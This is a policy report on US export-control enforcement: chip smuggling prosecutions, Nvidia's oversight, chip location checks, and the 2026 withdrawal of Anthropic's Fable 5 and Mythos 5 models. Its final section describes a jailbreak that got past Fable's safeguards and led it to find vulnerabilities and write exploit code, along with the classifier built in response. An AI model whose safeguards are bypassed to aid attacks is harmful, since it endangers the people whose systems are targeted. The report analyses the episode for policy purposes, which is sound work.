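The largest case may still be open. It involves TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer for which it had made a matching chip. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (carried by Claims Journal, 2025). *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty. The outcome may depend on what TSMC knew or should have suspected about Sophgo, because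 the direct product rule for Huawei applies only when the manufacturer has knowledge of Huawei's involvement.

### Do the penalties deter?

Applied Materials lost money on the 54 sales, because the penalty was twice the value of the equipment. But it was trying to keep SMIC as a customer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said that losing all of SMIC's business would have cost the company more than $1 billion a year, about four times the penalty. The penalty equals about three and a half days of the company's fiscal 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion, and it came more than three years after the last shipment.

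The risk of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose a company earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. A penalty of twice the sale price outweighs that profit only if the company thinks its chance of having to pay is more than one in four (0.25 × $2 = 50 cents). If the penalty is half the sale price, as in Bosch's case, even certain punishment only cancels the profit. Lenient treatment encourages companies to report themselves, but it weakens the deterrent for a company that expects to qualify for it.

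Lawyers think BIS is trying to make penalties large enough to matter to companies. An export control lawyer named Fisher-Owens told Kharon, a risk research company, that the Applied Materials penalty reflected a perception that big companies take little notice of small penalties. He noted that BIS had made a point of mentioning the company's revenue. McBride and Dibble also think BIS is trying to make penalties more than a cost of doing business. In 2022, Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under President Biden, had already announced higher penalties for serious cases and stopped letting companies settle without admitting what they had done.

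Penalties can't deter a company that doesn't know the rule. Kharon reported that Coastal PVA, a small California firm that paid more than $1.5 million in April 2026 for selling brushes to SMIC, had no export compliance procedures. For a large exporter, the suspended denial order is a stronger threat than the fine. Applied Materials earned about 90 percent of its revenue abroad, so an active order could cripple the company. But the order would also hurt chip factories in allied countries that depend on the company's machines, and after the ZTE reversal a company might doubt that the U.S. government would keep such an order in place.

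In a joint statement in November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported an "eighteen-fold increase" in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration, and counted 17 defendants in chip smuggling cases. The departments did not explain the comparison. It can hardly refer to total dollars. Eighteen times Seagate's $300 million penalty under Biden alone would be $5.4 billion, while the 2025 and 2026 settlements in the table add up to about $430 million.

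### The enforcers' budget and the halt in listings

BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Some of its most useful staff are export control officers, who work abroad and visit buyers to check that goods are where they should be. In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen of these officers, and one of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia.

Hiring more investigators will achieve less if the Entity List is out of date. Exyte's flowmeters needed a license only because BIS had listed SMIC, and the same delivery to an unlisted factory would normally have been legal. BIS stopped adding names to the list in October 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a committee of several departments had approved listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory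 chip maker CXMT, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) reported that, according to one source who spoke to Reuters, BIS head Kessler had himself tried to avoid new listings since late 2025. BIS did not directly address the delay but said it uses many tools, including the list, every day.

The halt had ended by November 23, 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling, and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. These listings did not clear the backlog of Chinese companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether they could block AI chip sales, because BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends a listing to foreign-made goods, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).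 BIS answered, correctly, that its rules already cover advanced chips made anywhere, but the omission could matter for other foreign-made products.

### Penalties and letters in place of rules

At the July 2026 House hearing, members of both parties questioned BIS's priorities. Gregory Meeks objected to the private letters, and his fellow Democrat Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security," S&P Global reported.

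Kessler has a point that another rule would not have stopped Cadence's employees, who were hiding a customer they knew BIS had listed. The objection is stronger in the Applied Materials case. BIS used a settlement with one company, reached after the shipments, to set out its view of what makes a product foreign, and no court reviewed that view. Other manufacturers with factories in several countries must now work out from that settlement how much production they must do abroad, although BIS could publish a definition.

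## How do restricted chips still reach China, and who is answerable?

In most US smuggling prosecutions, restricted chips left for China as ordinary freight with false papers. A company in the United States or Southeast Asia claimed to be buying servers for its own use or for a permitted customer, then sent them on. Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user, and each can say it knew only the next buyer. So far, prosecutors have charged brokers, owners of small trading companies and people who worked for one large server maker, but not Nvidia or the server maker itself.

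### One server's route to China

The most detailed public account concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, its co-founder; Steven Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the indictment without naming the company. Sun has pleaded guilty, but the claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

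Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if the company were buying them for itself. Nvidia was one step further up the supply chain and would have seen only demand from an established American manufacturer.

According to the indictment, the defendants and Company-1 gave the manufacturer's compliance team false documents naming Company-1 as the end user to get the team to approve the buyer. A board member and a sales manager allegedly knew the real destination, while the colleagues responsible for checking it did not.

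The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. The paperwork for this stage could look normal because Company-1 existed and did receive the servers.

A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, which went to China. Prosecutors do not accuse the company of knowing about the scheme, but repackaging is a recognized warning sign, and whoever carried the boxes on the last leg had a Chinese delivery address.

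In August 2025 the manufacturer audited Company-1's stock. The defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers, and they reused some of these for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas. Sun also lied to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

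Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court.

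Supermicro has cut ties with all three men and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. That statement does not address what its former leaders knew, and Liaw sat on the board at the time. American law can hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit on the job if they act at least partly for its benefit, so Supermicro's best defense may be that the men deceived its compliance staff.

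### Operation Gatekeeper and smaller cases

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. The network used straw buyers, who pretended to be buying for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses replaced the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand and described the chips as "adapters" or "contactor controllers," according to Morrison Foerster.

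The Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had received more than $50 million in transfers from China, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. The government also charged the head of a Virginia IT company and the owner of a New York technology company, and seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

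Other cases follow a similar pattern:

| Case | Method prosecutors describe | Sum | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California (August 2025) | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida (November 2025) | Front company and fake contracts for Malaysia and Thailand | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | Four people charged |
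| California technology executive (October 2026) | False paperwork, with shipments through Malaysia and Singapore | $300 million in servers | One person arrested |

The sums are not directly comparable, because the first two are payments and the third is the value of the goods. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports the October arrest. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them through Thailand.

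For some chips, the route may start with a legal purchase. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had acquired advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. The original seller may not need a license for a sale within the United States, and it no longer owns the chips when they go abroad.

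### How many chips are smuggled?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled to China. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports about smuggling networks and had to make assumptions about unreported trade. The median is a rough guide at best, because the top of their range is dozens of times the bottom.

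Court cases allow a rough check on how many chips have been diverted. The three largest prosecutions involve about $970 million worth of goods that defendants allegedly diverted or tried to divert ($510 million, $300 million and $160 million). Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, or about $34,500 each, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). At that price, the goods in the three prosecutions amount to roughly 28,000 chips. If Company-1 sent everything it bought to China, the total rises to about 86,000.

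These figures cover several years and only the networks that investigators found, so they are compatible with Grunewald and Fist's median but can't confirm it. They make the bottom of the range look low. The uncertainty about Megaspeed is also large, because its purchases alone roughly matched the median estimate for a whole year.

### Why Nvidia may not know where its chips go

Nvidia's accounts show that chips can be billed to one country and shipped to another. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, the company billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, but less than 2 percent of its shipments went there. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing and that the products almost always went elsewhere.

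A large cloud company can pay through its Singapore office for servers that a factory in Taiwan builds for a data center in Europe, so the gap doesn't measure smuggling. But the gap does mean that investigators can learn little about a chip's destination from the billing address. Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, which is no better guide to where the chips are.

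In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, a Fortune commentary, Caro (2026) argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. That fairly describes its incentives, but Nvidia could separate billing from shipping in its own accounts, so it evidently knew the first delivery address. It is much less likely to know where the chips go after a server builder puts them in a machine and sells it to a reseller, who may sell it again.

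### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company, bought a great deal of Nvidia hardware from 2023 on. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice say that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

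Investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped send chips to China. The allegation became more specific on December 8, 2026, when a new indictment added the owner of a company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems to an alleged conspiracy involving Megaspeed, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). The indictment connects Megaspeed to the Supermicro-linked case, but it does not show that the chips were used for missiles, since a supplier of military parts can also trade in servers. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips.

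Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. It is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

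Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspecting its data centers, because it seemed not to want inspectors "to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements can be true, since a seller can drop a customer over unresolved doubts without concluding that the customer is a smuggler. But the government had asked for Nvidia's records the month before, so the inspections may not have been the only reason Nvidia stopped selling.

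The official statement on the investigation accused neither Nvidia nor Commerce officials of wrongdoing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). House Democrats have asked Commerce whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry.

### Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company run by Alice Huang, bought Nvidia's products and came under US federal investigation over whether it helped Chinese companies evade export controls.

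Some US officials suspect that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the evidence so far suggested she was probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations reported by other media, and Beijing rejects them. Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information, did not believe she was an intelligence asset and never received a US government briefing warning him about her.

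Jensen Huang stepped down on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. On November 23 the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. It said input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). President Trump praised the decision. The board relied on the government's assessment while the criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open.

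Nvidia has since described several changes to its oversight. It has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. The board committee is the most relevant change to the conflict of interest, because the other changes involve officers who work under Huang.

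### From "no evidence" to "regretfully"

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that one of Nvidia's largest systems weighs nearly two tonnes and said buyers monitored themselves carefully. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

The weight of a system was a weak argument against smuggling, because smugglers were sending servers by commercial freight. There was also some evidence of smuggling by the time of Huang's remark. In February 2025 Singapore had charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines, although officials did not know whether the servers ended up in China. If the Supermicro indictment is accurate, Company-1 was sending hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers to China in the weeks around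 Huang's remark. He may not have known that, but Nvidia also received the Commerce Department's request about Megaspeed that May.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public. He replied that his earlier statement was not a lie, because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. According to CBS News, he also testified that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China, which would mean the leaks occur further down the supply chain. He said he did not recall federal officials ever questioning him about smuggling.

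Most of this testimony is about what he believed. His written statement says that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. "Knowledge" in the export regulations is broader than belief, so the important evidence is what warnings Nvidia received and when. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show this.

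### Who should have to know?

The law already punishes a seller who deliberately avoids asking questions. But a company that checks little can be safer than one that checks and finds something suspicious, because the discovery may make its next sale illegal. A duty to check would remove some of that advantage.

BIS already imposes such a duty on companies that want a license to sell H200 chips to China. They must screen buyers and have procedures for checking who will use the chips, including customers who rent them remotely. Until November 2026, a seller that needed no license to sell to a Malaysian company did not have to meet these conditions. A sale to a Chinese buyer's front company in Malaysia could therefore receive less scrutiny than an open sale to China.

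The strongest case is for making server builders responsible for the first check, because they choose the buyer, negotiate the order and often deliver and service the machines. A serious check would continue after delivery and confirm that the servers are running in the buyer's data center. The Supermicro case shows the risk of leaving this to the builder, since people who earn money from a sale can help the buyer deceive the people who check it. An outside auditor who reports to the board would be harder to mislead in this way, though a warehouse of convincing dummy servers could still fool one.

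Nvidia doesn't deal directly with most final buyers, so it can't interview them all. But it sells to many server builders, so it could notice if one little-known company were ordering from several of them. It also designs the chips, and only it can build a location check into them. Making Nvidia liable for every diverted chip would be harsh, because the company would be responsible for lies told to companies it doesn't control.

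Data center operators can see who logs in and from where. Morrison Foerster advises them to keep login records and to put audit rights in their contracts. These measures can help an honest operator catch a dishonest tenant, but they don't help if the operator is itself the front company.

Banks can see payments that the other parties miss. ALX Solutions was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it shipped, and it received payments from companies that did not appear as buyers. Janford Realtor had no legitimate role in the chip industry. A bank that compared each company's business with its transfers from China could have found both suspicious. Banks already have to report suspicious transactions under money laundering law, so looking for such mismatches would add less new work for them than for most companies. But a bank usually cannot tell a restricted server from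 an ordinary one on an invoice, and honest technology traders in Hong Kong and Singapore also receive money from China.

### Could the chips report where they are?

A location check would not depend on what a buyer says. In the usual proposal, a trusted computer at a known place sends a random number to a chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends the answer back. The computer measures the time this takes, which limits how far away the chip can be:

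maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a response to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. This check would have exposed the dummy servers, because a replica has no working chip to sign a response.

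The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory by giving Commerce six months to require location verification on advanced chips before export. License holders would also have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip had moved to an unauthorized location or that someone had tampered with it.

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 against building "kill switches" and backdoors into chips, because hackers could find and exploit them. His objection is strong against a mechanism that can disable a chip remotely but weaker against a signed reply that reveals only a rough location, although any new function in a chip's software needs protection from attack. Location tracking also carries a commercial risk. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and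 cited American calls for tracking. Buyers in other countries might also prefer a supplier whose chips the US government cannot track.

The location check also has practical limits. Smugglers who extract a chip's secret key can use a computer in Malaysia to respond to the check while the chip is in China. A chip disconnected from the internet does not respond, which is suspicious but does not show where the chip is. The check does not identify who is using a chip, so a chip in Johor would pass even if a Chinese company were renting its computing power.

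Nvidia says it has deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. When it described such monitoring software in December 2025, installation was optional. An optional check can help honest data center operators track their equipment, but smugglers will leave it off. To catch them, Nvidia or the government would have to make the check a condition of sale and investigate chips that stop responding.

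## How did the United States use an export control to withdraw two AI models?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were *hosted models*, which customers use over the internet while the *model weights* (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay on the provider's servers. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Commerce lifted the requirement 18 days later. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

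### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic says Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep the public from using those abilities.

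On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," without explaining it.

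Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter, a private notice from BIS to a single company. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported that Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model to any foreign country or to any foreign person inside the United States. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

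Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. That mismatch became part of a wider legal dispute over whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

### Why Americans lost access too

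An American in Ohio needed no license to use Fable, but Anthropic would have had to know that the user was American. People who open an account usually give an email address but not their nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that they can also fake their location with a commercial privacy service.

Even reliable location data would not have identified everyone the order barred, because it covered foreign persons living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Birthplace would not have identified them either, since permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. An Indian engineer with a green card could use the model, but a colleague on a work visa could not. The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic could face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, so the safe course was to block all users.

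R Street calls compliance by nationality "completely impossible." Anthropic claimed only that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With a few weeks' notice, it might have readmitted customers who proved their status. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect nationality data.

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for Americans too and knew the order would do this. The 90-minute demand supports that reading because, by Anthropic's account, officials asked for the models' removal, not for a block on foreigners. A White House official told Axios, "We never wanted this to happen." That may be true of the letter, which came only after hours of phone calls had failed, but it is harder to believe of the shutdown.

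### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the following Monday. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new *classifier*, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

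On June 26 Lutnick partly reversed the order. He allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the approval covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Because approval was based on the employer, nobody had to check each worker's nationality.

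The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the models, since they could vet 100 organizations but not the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic also promised government testers more early access to its models and a "significant" amount of computing power.

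Anthropic calls these proposals an extension of nearly two years of joint testing, but it negotiated them while its best public model was offline. The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the license requirement ended. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have the model.

### The two accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on science and technology, wrote on the record the day after the shutdown that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court," according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Other officials spoke anonymously to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026). The right-hand column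 of the table combines Anthropic's public statements with what people close to the company told reporters.

| Disputed point | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened up the cyber abilities of Mythos | It was narrow, and other public models could do the same things |
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway | The government had explicitly approved the launch |
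| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei, the chief executive, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything, and officials gave it no details |
| Did China have access? | A China-linked group may have reached Mythos | Officials did not raise this in the talks about Fable |

Some of the disagreement was about trust. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

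### What the evidence has settled

Anthropic has confirmed that the Amazon researchers' jailbreak got past Fable's safeguards and that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned.

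A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards without reaching its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defense. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable than for earlier models. Anthropic says the jailbreak reached only requests within this margin.

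Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. It reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. When Anthropic tested eight models on the exploit, all of them could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, also read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not wholly independent.

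Officials gave a different reason for singling out Fable, with one telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the danger was that a better jailbreak might unlock the underlying model's abilities. That worry is reasonable, since Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But Commerce lifted the controls once the new classifier was in place, and that classifier was aimed at the technique Amazon reported. It would hardly have been enough if the underlying model had been the problem.

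The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the Commerce Department, could have settled more of this. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, experts in the department that issued the order thought well of the safeguards Fable had at launch, which weakens the charge of recklessness. But this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, and even strong safeguards can have a serious gap.

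Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable on request, but the two sides give conflicting accounts of whether it also refused to repair the flaw. Both agree that officials asked the company on Friday to take the model down, and Fable stayed up until after the letter arrived. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company began by saying "this is not a real issue." The remark is plausible, because Anthropic argued that day that the jailbreak was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. But 90 minutes was very little time to diagnose and fix a problem that, by the company's account, nobody had described to it.

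The evidence that the government gave prior approval is weaker than Anthropic's account suggests. One source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object.

The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls some weeks earlier, when a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party was given access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic described the organization as a global telecom company and said Anthropic had cut off its access without needing the threat. Both accounts confirm an earlier dispute over foreign access, but neither shows that it caused the June 12 letter.

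The dispute arose partly because the industry had no common scale for rating jailbreaks, so Sacks could consider a finding serious while Anthropic considered it minor. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much more they let a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. Anthropic and the administration disagreed mainly about the first two.

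### "It wasn't based on a phone call"

In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He confirmed that it had not gone through interagency review, which in his view is-informed letters don't need, S&P Global reported. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the alarm. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own view of the risk of letting the model spread.

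When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government may well have assessed the underlying model before launch, since CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic for such tests. But less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, which left little time to evaluate the jailbreak.

Kessler's answer on process also didn't resolve a question that two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had put to Lutnick in a June 18 letter about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They noted that Commerce had reportedly relied on the section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on emerging technologies, which has its own requirements for interagency review and public notice, and asked whether the department had met them. They also asked whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic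 would have to do to get the order lifted.

Officials had given conflicting answers to that last question. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed, which Anthropic could do. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which Anthropic had no control over.

Security researchers objected that the order hurt defenders of computer systems. Dozens signed an open letter calling on the administration to "Free Fable," CyberScoop reported. Moussouris, who signed it, argued that defense improves when defenders can find the same flaws as attackers and fix them faster. This objection is strong if Anthropic's comparison is right, because attackers could then have used another model for the same work while defenders lost their best one. If the jailbreak had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, a short interruption for defenders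 would have been justified.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned the administration's motive. He said it had often been willing to weaken export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic," which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection with those earlier disputes. The quick settlement gives his denial some support, since an administration that wanted to punish the company could have kept the controls in place longer.

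Policy analysts who disagree about regulation criticized the action on similar grounds. R Street, which opposes licensing for AI models, complained that Commerce had acted against one company without published criteria. Transformer thinks dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called Commerce's action "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Andrew Reddie, a policy scholar at Berkeley, warned that any model can be jailbroken, so a government that demanded perfect resistance would leave no useful frontier models on the market. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a law with clear procedures.

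### The executive order of June 2

Administration officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" an executive order that President Trump had signed a week before Fable's release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary system for checking new models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials.

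Anthropic could not have followed this system in June, because the departments had until August 1 to design it. Fox Business reported that the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case, so officials may have meant that the company had ignored the spirit of the order. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch, including on tests of Fable's safeguards.

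The Fable directive conflicted with the executive order's purpose but not its text. Trump had signed the order partly to spare developers "overly burdensome regulation." R Street called the directive the very preclearance regime that the order had ruled out, but the order only bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing. Commerce relied instead on its existing powers under ECRA, which the order did not change.

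### OpenAI's screened release

On June 25, while Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

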